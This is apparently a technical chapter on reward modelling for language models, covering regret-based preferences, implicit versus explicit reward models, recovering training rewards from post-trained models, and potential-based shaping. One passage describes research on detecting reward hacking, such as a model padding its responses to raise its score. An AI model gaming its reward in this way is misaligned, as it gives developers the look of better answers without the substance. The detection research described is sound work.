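So far, we have assumed that labellers judge responses by their return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge by regret, which measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best possible. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher return because it has collected more reward so far, but the second has the lower regret because it acted as well as it could. They also collected people's preferences in a delivery game on a grid, and regret predicted these preferences better than return did.

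With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, the regret of a fragment that leads from s to s' and earns a total reward F is

V*(s) − (F + V*(s')),

where V* is the ordinary optimal value, without a penalty for straying from a reference.

For complete responses to one prompt, the two ways of judging give the same preferences, so the developer doesn't need to know which one the labellers used. Both responses start from x and end the episode, so V*(x) is the same for both and V*(s') is zero. The regret of y is then V*(x) − R(x, y). When we subtract one response's regret from the other's, V*(x) cancels and leaves the difference in outcome reward. Knox and colleagues point out this special case, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a version for text generation in which the value function of any policy can replace V*.

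This benefit depends on deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, return includes the effect of luck, but the full definition of regret excludes it. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return but may still have been a bad decision, so a labeller who judges by regret and one who judges by return would disagree about it. Luck can't cause this disagreement when each action only appends a token.

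For unfinished responses, return and regret can differ even with deterministic transitions. Suppose a correct solution to a maths problem earns 3 at the end and a wrong one earns 0. A labeller sees two half-written solutions, one sound and the other containing an error that the length limit leaves no room to correct. Neither has earned anything yet, so a labeller who judges by return is indifferent. A labeller who judges by regret compares values of 3 and 0 and prefers the sound one 95% of the time.

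A developer who collects labels on unfinished responses may therefore fit the wrong model. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), fitting the return model to preferences based on regret yields a reward equivalent to the optimal advantage function, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). When each action appends a token, this equals

r(s, a) + V*(s') − V*(s),

which is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*. Over a complete response, it adds up to R(x, y) − V*(x), so the mistake changes only the prompt constant. The ranking of complete answers stays correct, but the reward of each step is misleading. In the maths example, the step that contains the error seems to cost 3, although the true reward arrives only at the end.

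Comparisons between fragments of equal length also can't determine a constant reward per token, because it cancels. Knox and colleagues found that the return model performed very badly in grid worlds with episodes of varying length unless they corrected for this. In comparisons between complete responses of different lengths, the constant doesn't cancel, so it affects the labels like any other part of the outcome reward.

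### Two reward models from the same comparisons

A typical dataset directly determines so few reward differences that much depends on how a reward model extends them to new responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole prompt and response. An implicit reward model scores a response by its implicit reward, so training it changes the probabilities that the language model assigns to responses.

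Razin and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that expressed agreement, labelled as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had almost completely reversed the intended preference on the paraphrases.

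The cause is how training on one response changes the scores of others. Suppose responses are one token long, the hidden representations stay fixed, and labellers prefer "yes" to "no". In an explicit model, training raises the score of every response whose hidden representation is more like that of "yes" than that of "no", which may well include "sure". In an implicit model, the loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, where the normalising term cancels, so training changes only the logits of "yes" and "no". The logits of "sure" and "nope" don't change, so their implicit rewards remain equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%.

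With longer responses, training can change probabilities in the wrong direction, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of alternatives in the same position, which often have a similar meaning.

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using a dataset of either general chat (UltraFeedback) or maths solutions (RewardMATH). The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

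| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

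The explicit models did better when the wording changed, but the implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. So neither kind of model is a neutral measure of what the labellers wanted. This is clearest with the two RewardMATH models, which were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but on the other maths benchmark one was nearly perfect and the second was close to guessing.

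Another proposed explanation for the gap is that an implicit model has the harder task of learning to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The implicit models recognised correct routes in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but never produced a correct route. The implicit reward measures only how much training has changed each answer's probability, so it can rank answers correctly even when the policy gives the correct ones almost no probability.

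## Inferring the reward from a post-trained model

A finished language model is itself evidence about the reward that shaped it. If the model is soft-optimal, it chooses among complete responses as it would choose a single token, and it answers prompt x with response y with probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

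R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward of the whole response. The second is the prompt constant, which equals V*(x), the value of the prompt. We can't calculate this constant from the two models because it depends on Z(x), the average of exp(R(x, y)/β) over the reference model's responses, which requires the rewards we are trying to infer.

Rafailov and colleagues reach the same formula by adding up the log-ratios of single tokens. (Their summary of the whole-response version has two misprints. The exponent should be R/β, and the last term of the solved formula should be +β log Z(x).)

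Their Theorem 1 gives a converse. For any fixed reference model and positive β, every class of rewards that produce the same Bradley-Terry preferences between responses to the same prompt contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), for some language model π. A developer can therefore consider only rewards of this form without excluding any Bradley-Terry preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this to insert the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The implicit reward is the only training reward for a model trained with DPO, but for a model trained with reinforcement learning it is an estimate of a separate score and can be wrong.

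### What the observer must know

The formula needs the probabilities from both models, and β. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and β = 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Trained model | Implicit reward | Implicit reward if we assume a uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80% | 50.7% | −0.046 | 0.042 |
| B | 0.1 | 15% | 25.9% | 0.054 | −0.025 |
| C | 0.2 | 5% | 23.4% | 0.154 | −0.035 |

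With all three ingredients, the implicit rewards are right up to the prompt constant, which is 0.046 here.

Without β, we know only the log-ratios, which are −0.46, 0.54 and 1.54. C's reward exceeds B's by as much as B's exceeds A's, but a gap of 1 could mean a reward difference of 0.1 if β = 0.1, or of 10 if β = 10. If the same β applied to every prompt, we can still compare the sizes of reward gaps on different prompts. To compare gaps between two models, we need the ratio of their values of β.

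Not knowing the reference model causes larger errors. An observer who assumes a uniform reference concludes that A is the best answer and C the worst, when the reverse is true. The trained model gives A often only because the reference model did, and training cut A's probability from 80% to 51%. In general, a soft-optimal model's most probable answer is the one with the highest R + β log π_ref, which may not be the one with the highest reward.

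Using the wrong reference model causes a similar error. Suppose a model goes through two rounds of reinforcement learning with rewards R₁ and R₂, and in each round the developers penalise divergence from the model at the start of that round. The log-ratio between the final model and the original one is then R₁/β₁ + R₂/β₂, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The observer recovers a weighted sum of the two rewards and needs the intermediate model to separate them.

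The sign of an implicit reward doesn't show on its own whether the training reward favoured or disfavoured a response. Rafailov and colleagues show that the implicit reward's average over the reference model's responses is −β times a divergence between the reference and trained models, so this average is negative whenever training has changed the model. In their experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell during DPO training, while the gap between them widened.

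### When the model is not soft-optimal

On a tree of texts, every model is soft-optimal for some reward, so the formula always returns a reward. Whether that reward resembles the training reward depends on how training went.

A model trained to completion without a penalty gives only the best responses. In the example, it would always answer C, even if the rewards were 0, 0 and 0.001. On a task with an automatic checker, every correct answer may earn the same reward, and an unpenalised model can then split its probability among them in any way without losing reward. We could then learn nothing about the reward from differences in the correct answers' log-ratios.

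With a penalty, a soft-optimal model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. If the reference model gives three correct solutions with probabilities of 2%, 1% and 1%, the trained model gives the first twice as often as each of the others. Anyone who knows the checker can therefore compare the proportions before and after training. If they have changed, either the training reward included something else, such as a bonus for short answers, or the model is not soft-optimal.

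*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives an objective for automatically checked tasks that includes a penalty for straying from the reference model. But a developer can set the penalty to zero, and an observer can't tell this from the resulting model's behaviour alone, because the behaviour fits soft-optimality at any β. Without the training record, the size of an implicit reward on checked tasks therefore has no clear meaning.

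Training that stops early fits neither the penalised nor the unpenalised ideal. If answers A, B and C each have their own logit, the first step of ordinary policy-gradient training changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward of 0.025. The changes are proportional to −0.020 for A, 0.011 for B and 0.009 for C. An observer who examined the model at this point would conclude that B is the best answer, even though C has a higher reward, because B appears three times as often as C in the samples the model learns from. A penalty doesn't affect this first step, because its gradient is zero while the trained and original models are identical.

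Clay and colleagues' experiments include an example of this with real models. They gave four models a reward of 1 for a response containing a certain film quotation and 0 otherwise, apart from a length penalty. If the runs used the same β and the resulting models were soft-optimal, the log-odds of the quotation would rise by about 1/β in every run. The last column is calculated from their before-and-after figures.

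| Model | Before training | After training | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | Not measurable |

The same reward looks twelve times larger in the first model than in the third. In the fourth, the quotation never appeared in 10,000 samples before or after training, so an observer would find no sign of the reward. A response that the starting model never samples earns no reward during training, however high its score would have been, so a behaviour's absence is weak evidence that the training reward for it was low.

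Behaviour can also change when the reward is uninformative. Clay and colleagues trained models on random scores between 0 and 1, which give every response the same expected reward. A soft-optimal model would therefore be identical to its reference. But one version of OLMo 3 that they trained this way on 100 maths prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school maths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at maths after training on a similarly narrow set. Under the formula, OLMo would seem to have been rewarded for wrong answers and Qwen for right ones, although the scores were unrelated to correctness.

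### Learning the ratio from samples

An outsider often has samples from a model but not its probabilities, and can't estimate a long response's probability by counting because almost every response is unique. Several research groups instead collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the baseline it started from. They then fit a score as if a labeller had preferred the trained model's response each time.

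Bayes' rule explains what such a score estimates. Suppose we see the two responses in random order and must guess which came from the trained model. The log-odds that it was y rather than y' are

log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − log(π(y' | x)/π_ref(y' | x)).

A Bradley-Terry score with enough data and flexibility therefore converges to the log-ratio of the two models, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. For a soft-optimal model, this is the training reward divided by β, so the method recovers the same class of rewards as the formula, but not the scale. Its advantage is that the learned scoring function can rate new texts without running either model. In practice, the result also depends on the scoring function's limits.

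We can judge a recovered reward by whether it predicts preferences, for example by scoring harmless text above toxic text, or by whether it matches the training reward, including the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. The second test requires a known training reward, so researchers who use it train the models themselves.

### Predicting preferences without recovering the reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a linear score to the network's internal representation of each text, with an added penalty whenever a toxic text scored higher than a non-toxic one. The recovered rewards classified held-out sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The abstract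 reports "up to 85%" accuracy in predicting human preferences, but the task was to sort sentences into toxic and non-toxic. Any good toxicity detector would do well on this task, whatever reward the model had been trained on.

Training barely changed the larger model's behaviour. Its chance of producing toxic text on a standard set of prompts fell from 23.7% to 22.2%, while the smaller model's fell from 12.4% to 6.7%. Yet the reward recovered from the larger model was more accurate, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from how well the network already represented toxicity. The trained model's outputs also mattered. After a badly conducted training run, the reward recovered from the smaller model was no better than chance.

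*Learning from Failures*, by Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), measured both prediction and recovery. They collected 20,000 pairs for each of several small models they had trained against a toxicity classifier. Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, gives extra weight to "failures", which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second scoring component learns only from these pairs and must separate the two items in each by a wider margin. The method can instead find failures by checking the reward against toxicity labels.

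To measure recovery, they shifted and rescaled the recovered and true rewards to a common standard and added up the differences. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most 2. The table gives results for Pythia-410M with the maximum-entropy version of each method, which uses a Bradley-Terry-style loss. F1 measures classification accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
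|---|---|---|
| No emphasis on failures | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Emphasis on wrongly ranked or nearly tied pairs | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Emphasis on failures identified from toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The inferred reward that classified best was the furthest from the true reward. The paper's text describes it as the closest, which contradicts the paper's table. The version with toxicity labels came closest, but it had extra information about the answer.

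Patel and colleagues prove that adding constraints for the failures shrinks the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that this reduces ambiguity. But a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. A soft-optimal model sometimes gives inferior answers, so in some pairs the trained model's response is the more toxic one. A method that requires a wide margin in favour of that response may exclude the true reward. This could explain the second row, although the paper doesn't test it.

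Retraining a model on the recovered reward is another popular check, but it can also succeed when the recovered reward differs from the true one. In Patel and colleagues' test on another small model, toxic outputs fell to about 6% with a failure-aware reward, 9% with an ordinary recovered reward and 4% with the true reward. Many different rewards penalise toxic text, and training on any of them would lower the rate.

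### What the methods do about ambiguity

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data and found eight that classified about equally well but differed in size. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others rewarded non-toxic text heavily. They regard this variety as a strength, because each reward might reflect a different human preference. However, a reward of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text expresses the same preferences as a reward of 0 and −10, because the two differ only by a constant. Users who choose between such rewards are therefore often choosing between equivalent ways of writing the same preferences.

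Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. The score is again linear in fixed features of the text. They start with a broad distribution over the weights and update it on pairs of responses in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. They tested this on models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly ones they had trained against a toxicity classifier. With Llama-3.2-1B, the recovered reward gave the trained model's response the higher score in about 75% of pairs.

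The log-determinant of the distribution's covariance measures the remaining ambiguity and falls as the distribution narrows. It was −196 with one round and −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs was 76.0% and 75.2% respectively. The fall looks large because it adds up over many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's hidden state, the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result in five rounds as in one if the data are the same, so the narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation.

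If the reward is a linear score of these features, a narrow distribution shows which score fits best. The distribution would narrow in the same way if the true reward were something else. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is restrictive and that weak features can hide the structure of the task.

Their distribution is more useful for flagging individual texts. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the spread of possible rewards distinguished the affected outputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. (AUROC is the probability that a random affected text scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The toxicity classifier's own output scored only 0.56 to 0.58. They also retrained the baseline on the average reward from each round. Training on the first-round reward produced meaningless fragments with no toxic words, such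 as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and cut toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. So a reward can rank ordinary pairs well and still fail badly once a model is trained to optimise it.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) don't try to resolve the ambiguity. They say they need only a reward that explains how behaviour shifted, not the exact training reward. Their method trains a network to pick out the trained model's response when it is mixed with four baseline responses to the same prompt. They tested it on Llama-2-7B, which they had trained on five known reward models in turn.

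The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89, and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of pairs. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that much of a language model's training reward can be recovered from its samples. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the baseline on each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to the original trained model's between 46% and 49% of the time, so it found the two nearly indistinguishable. Retraining was less effective at reducing the divergence between the models. In one comparison, the divergence fell from 0.046 to 0.024, so about half of it remained.

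*IR³* is meant to find reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of giving a better answer. Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. They flag the features that contribute unusually much to the scores of known hacked responses. For a model that had learnt to write overlong responses, they found 22 such features, including ones for padding and for repeating a point. The flagged part of the reward identified hacked responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three settings. When they penalised this part and trained again, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%.

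The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it works best for flaws that someone already suspects. The features it lists describe the fitted network and may not match how the original reward model worked, because two networks can give every response the same score and still split into different features.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops soft-optimality and assumes only that each demonstrator's expected return is within a declared amount ε of the best possible. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy this constraint for every demonstrator. This suits a model whose training stopped early, because the observer doesn't need to know how the model's probabilities depend on reward, but the observer still needs some basis for choosing ε.

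A single demonstrator may also rule out very few rewards. The trained model in the table with answers A, B and C has an expected reward of 0.073, which is 0.127 short of the best. If we set ε to 0.13, the true rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 remain possible, but so do rewards of 0.25, 0 and 0, which make A the best answer. A constant reward is always possible. As a convention for choosing among the possible rewards, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues take the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline known to be worse.

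Several poor demonstrators can together determine what a good one would do, if their strengths cover the whole task. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made mistakes with the other four. The learnt score ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. A maximum-entropy method did so 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it treated the demonstrators' frequent mistakes as signs of high reward. The demonstrators were synthetic, so the test doesn't show how well the approach would recover the reward behind a real post-trained model.

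### Rewards from models that only imitate

The models discussed so far were all trained with some reward. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) claims that any model trained by next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model, called the endogenous reward. It treats the logits as a soft-optimal agent's Q-function and reverses the Bellman recursion to obtain a reward for each token. It proves that this reward is equivalent to the one a form of inverse reinforcement learning would learn from the same training text. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues) relies on a similar equivalence.

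The equivalence is real, and it follows from the one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions on a tree. Fitting text by maximum likelihood and fitting a reward to a soft-optimal writer of that text are the same problem in different notation. There is no reference model here, only an entropy bonus with some weight α. If we add up the endogenous reward over a complete response, the values cancel as usual and leave

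α log π(y | x) + a prompt constant.

The endogenous reward therefore ranks complete responses to a prompt by the probability the model assigns them, and it contains no information beyond the model's probabilities.

The endogenous reward may not be one that anyone pursued, because the text came from many people with different aims and the fitted reward explains only their combined output. Suppose half of the people who answer a question online recommend tea and half recommend coffee, all with complete conviction. A model that imitates them gives each answer half the time, and its endogenous reward is equal for both. This reward describes a writer who is indifferent between tea and coffee, although none of the real writers was.

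The proof also does not show that probable answers are good answers. That is an empirical question, and Li, Xu and colleagues report encouraging results. Their reward outperformed existing methods that use a language model as a judge, and in some cases beat reward models trained on human preferences. These results show that a model's probabilities help predict the quality of answers, but they do not show that the method recovered a training reward, because there was none to recover.

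They also prove that further reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward tightens the bound on how far the model falls short of its demonstrator. The bound grows with the square of the response length after imitation alone, but only in proportion to length after reinforcement learning. We can calculate the effect of this training in a simple case, where the reward is α log π and the penalty for moving away from π has weight β. The new model's probabilities are then proportional to π raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = β, two answers at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. Training makes likely answers more likely, which helps if the imitated writers were usually right but reinforces their errors if they were not.

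## What token-level scores can and cannot show

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives every token a score, its implicit reward, and it is tempting to read these scores as a record of what the training reward paid for each word. Rafailov and colleagues derive what the score measures in a soft-optimal model:

β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s') − V*(s).

A token's score is its advantage, which is its own reward, r(s, a), plus the change in the value of the text. When the only reward comes at the end of the response, r(s, a) is zero for every token before the last, so the score of each of those tokens is only the change in value.

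### Advantage and reward

Suppose a model is solving an equation, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half the time, the reference model opens with "Let" and uses algebra, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. Otherwise it opens with "Try" and guesses, which gives the right answer 20% of the time. With β = 1, the value of the prompt is 0.62. It rises to 0.86 after "Let" and falls to 0.30 after "Try". The two opening words therefore score 0.24 and −0.32, although the training reward assigned no reward to either word.

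Suppose a different training reward gives a response 0.57 for opening with "Let", regardless of its answer. The two opening words get the same scores as before. Only the token scores summed over complete responses distinguish the two rewards.

| Response | Total score if only correct answers earn reward | Total score if only "Let" earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Let", right answer | 0.38 | 0.24 |
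| "Let", wrong answer | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| "Try", right answer | 0.38 | −0.32 |
| "Try", wrong answer | −0.62 | −0.32 |

A high score for a word may only mean that good answers tend to follow it. A better test of whether the training reward favoured the word is to compare the total scores of complete responses that differ in little else.

Token scores also depend on the reference model's abilities. If the reference model were equally good at algebra and guessing, both opening words would score zero, even with the same training reward.

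### How well token scores locate mistakes

An advantage can still help find where a response went wrong. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Pythia 2.8B, a small language model they had trained with DPO on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In their main example, the writer of a post had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary so that the offer became 250,000 and the job a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the two errors, although the training comparisons were only between whole summaries.

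Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, and it rests on a few examples. Researchers have since measured the same ability with ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which a model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score on this test is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026).

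*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compares several kinds of model on ProcessBench. Here, "outcome labels" are training labels that show only whether the final answer was correct.

| Scores | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Steps | 42.1 |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B (better of two versions) | Steps | 28.4 |
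| Nikulkov's method, Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 44.9 |
| Implicit rewards from DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 43.2 |
| The same without the reference model | Outcomes | 42.8 |
| Chan and colleagues' attention shares, Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 24.7 |

Implicit rewards contain information about individual steps. They beat some models trained on step labels but are far behind the best of them, and their F1 falls from 72.1 on school maths to 26.7 on the hardest olympiad problems. Leaving out the reference model hardly changes the average, so on this test the model's plain probabilities locate errors about as well as the log-ratio that is interpreted as an advantage in the theory.

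Part of the shortfall arises because ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, which differs from whether they help the final answer. A wrong step may do no harm, for example if a later step corrects it, and a valid step can lead to a dead end. Nikulkov makes the same distinction between the expected outcome and the intrinsic quality of an unfinished text. In one of his examples, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow, because the rest of the list could have been worse.

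A second cause is the training data, which covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes token scores as "weakly identified" because training constrains only their sum over a complete response. With unlimited data on every possible response, this would not be a problem, because the sums would determine the model's probability for each complete response, and those probabilities determine the probability of each token. Even then, the division of the training reward among the tokens would remain unknown.

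The earlier two-token example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the data fix the probabilities of the responses aa and bb at 0.6 and 0.1 but leave ab and ba open. The probability of starting with a could then be either 0.65 or 0.85. At 0.65, the two tokens of aa score 0.26 and 0.61, and at 0.85 they score 0.53 and 0.34. The total is the same in both cases, but the first token gets more of the credit in the second case.

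Gao and colleagues address this weakness by training the score at every point in the response to predict whether the final answer will be correct. They label every unfinished version of a sampled response according to whether its final answer was correct, so a partial response that usually leads to correct answers gets mostly positive labels. With Qwen3-0.6B, this method achieved an average F1 of 39.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for DPO and 25.4 for an implicit reward trained on outcome labels. With Qwen3-8B, the gain over DPO was smaller, from 42.4 to 45.6. Some of the original weakness may also come from formatting, since the training responses had a tagged structure that the test solutions lacked.

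Nikulkov applies a similar idea to ordinary reward models, which developers normally train only on the score at the last token. These models' scores halfway through a pair of responses identified the better one only 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Extra training to predict the final score from every token raised the largest model's accuracy from 60% to 89%. So a reward model's scores in the middle of a response are close to noise unless its developers trained it to score partial responses.

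*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* concludes that step labels still help most when the aim is to find wrong steps. It bases this on its ProcessBench results, where a model trained on pseudo-labels for the steps did very badly.

Unreliable token scores can also make training worse. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with an automatic checker and measured its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. The average was 14.5% with the checker alone, 14.0% with added advantages from the DPO reward, and 13.3% with added advantages from the outcome-trained implicit reward. Adding the scores trained at every point raised it to 16.3%. With Qwen3-8B, even the DPO scores raised the average slightly, from 33.5% to 34.3%.

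### Adding token rewards without changing the objective

A developer may want to give a model feedback on each token but still have it optimise the original outcome reward. Potential shaping makes this possible, and for text generation it takes five steps.

1. Choose a potential Φ that depends only on the prompt and the text so far.
2. Set Φ to zero on every complete response, including those that end at a length limit.
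3. For each token, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with the same γ as in the return.
4. Keep Φ fixed during training.
5. Add up the extra terms over several responses to the same prompt, discounting them if γ is below 1. Every total should equal −Φ(x).

For example, let γ = 1 and let the potential be an estimate of the chance of success. A correct three-step solution has potentials of 0.4 at the prompt, 0.6 after the first step, 0.9 after the second and 0 at the end, so its extra terms are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.9. A wrong solution has potentials of 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0 at the same points, so its extra terms are 0.3, −0.5 and −0.2. Both sets of extra terms add up to −0.4.

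A developer who removed the −0.9 on the last step of the correct solution, thinking it a mistake, would be left with totals of 0.5 and −0.4 (or −0.2 if the wrong solution also lost its last term). The extra terms would then be a bonus for responses that looked promising. With the −0.9 kept, the last step still earns 0.1 once the true reward of 1 for a correct answer is added. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep the potential below 0.9 in robot tasks with a goal reward of 1, so that reaching the goal always earns a positive amount.

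The fifth step is decisive because it catches any error in the other steps that would change the soft-optimal model. On a tree of texts, two token-level rewards give the same soft-optimal model exactly when their totals over each response differ by a constant that depends only on the prompt. The check requires only a few sampled responses, preferably of different lengths and with different verdicts.

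Papers disagree about the fourth step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, warn that the usual guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that it still holds. The sum telescopes as long as the number added on reaching a text equals the number subtracted on leaving it. If one version of the potential scores a whole response, the total is −Φ(x) for that version, whatever the model wrote. But if different versions score responses to the same prompt, the totals differ for reasons unrelated to the responses, which distorts comparisons between them during training. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored rewards whenever they update the potential, though freezing the potential is simpler.

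### Three designs put to the check

The Length Value Model predicts how much longer a response will continue. Each token has a reward of −(1 − γ), so the value with n tokens left is −(1 − γⁿ), which lies between −1 and 0 and approaches 0 near the end. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose using the predictions of a frozen copy of the model as a potential Φ, with Φ set to zero at the end of the text and the same discount as the task. The discounted extra terms then add up to −Φ(x) for every response to a prompt x, so they don't change how those responses rank. The paper doesn't test the proposal with reinforcement learning.

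Adding a length penalty directly to the reward changes the objective. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.63 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.95 for one of 300, so the new objective favours shorter responses.

The discount needs care because language-model training often uses γ = 1. If a developer kept γ = 0.99 in the shaping terms but did not discount the return, these terms would no longer cancel. With a potential that predicted the remaining length exactly, the 300-token response would gain about 1.7 more than the 100-token one, so the shaping would reward the model for writing more.

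The basic form of Chan and colleagues' attention-based method fails the check because it doubles every total, while the averaged form passes. The shares' low ProcessBench score suggests that passing doesn't make them a good guide to individual tokens. One reason, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that attention weights are never negative. Every token's share therefore has the same sign as the final score, so even a serious error gets positive credit when the answer's final score is positive.

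The third design does change the objective, although its paper includes a proof that it doesn't. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, train a "thinking reward model" on pairs of reasoning traces that both reach the right answer. Its score r_t therefore rates how clear and efficient the reasoning is. They combine it with a checker's verdict r_v, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

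r = r_v (1 − α + α σ(r_t)), with α = 0.2.

A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on the reasoning. The paper's Theorem 5.1 states that this reward has the same optimal policies as the checker's verdict alone.

The proof presents the bonus for good reasoning as potential shaping, where the potential of a text is its thinking score if the final answer is correct and zero otherwise. The extra terms telescope, and the proof sets the potential of the prompt to zero but keeps that of the complete response. For a correct response, the extra terms therefore sum to its thinking score, which differs from one correct response to another.

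This breaks the rule that the potential must be zero at the end. If Zhang, Li and colleagues had followed the rule, the total bonus would have been zero for every response. Their training algorithm uses only the total, so the thinking reward would have had no effect. The potential also depends on the correctness of an answer the model hasn't written yet, so it isn't a function of the text so far.

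A small example disproves the theorem. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, one clear, with σ(r_t) = 0.9, and one muddled, with σ(r_t) = 0.3. Under the checker alone, both earn 1, and any mixture of the two is optimal. Under the combined reward they earn 0.98 and 0.86, so the only optimal policy is to always give the clear response.

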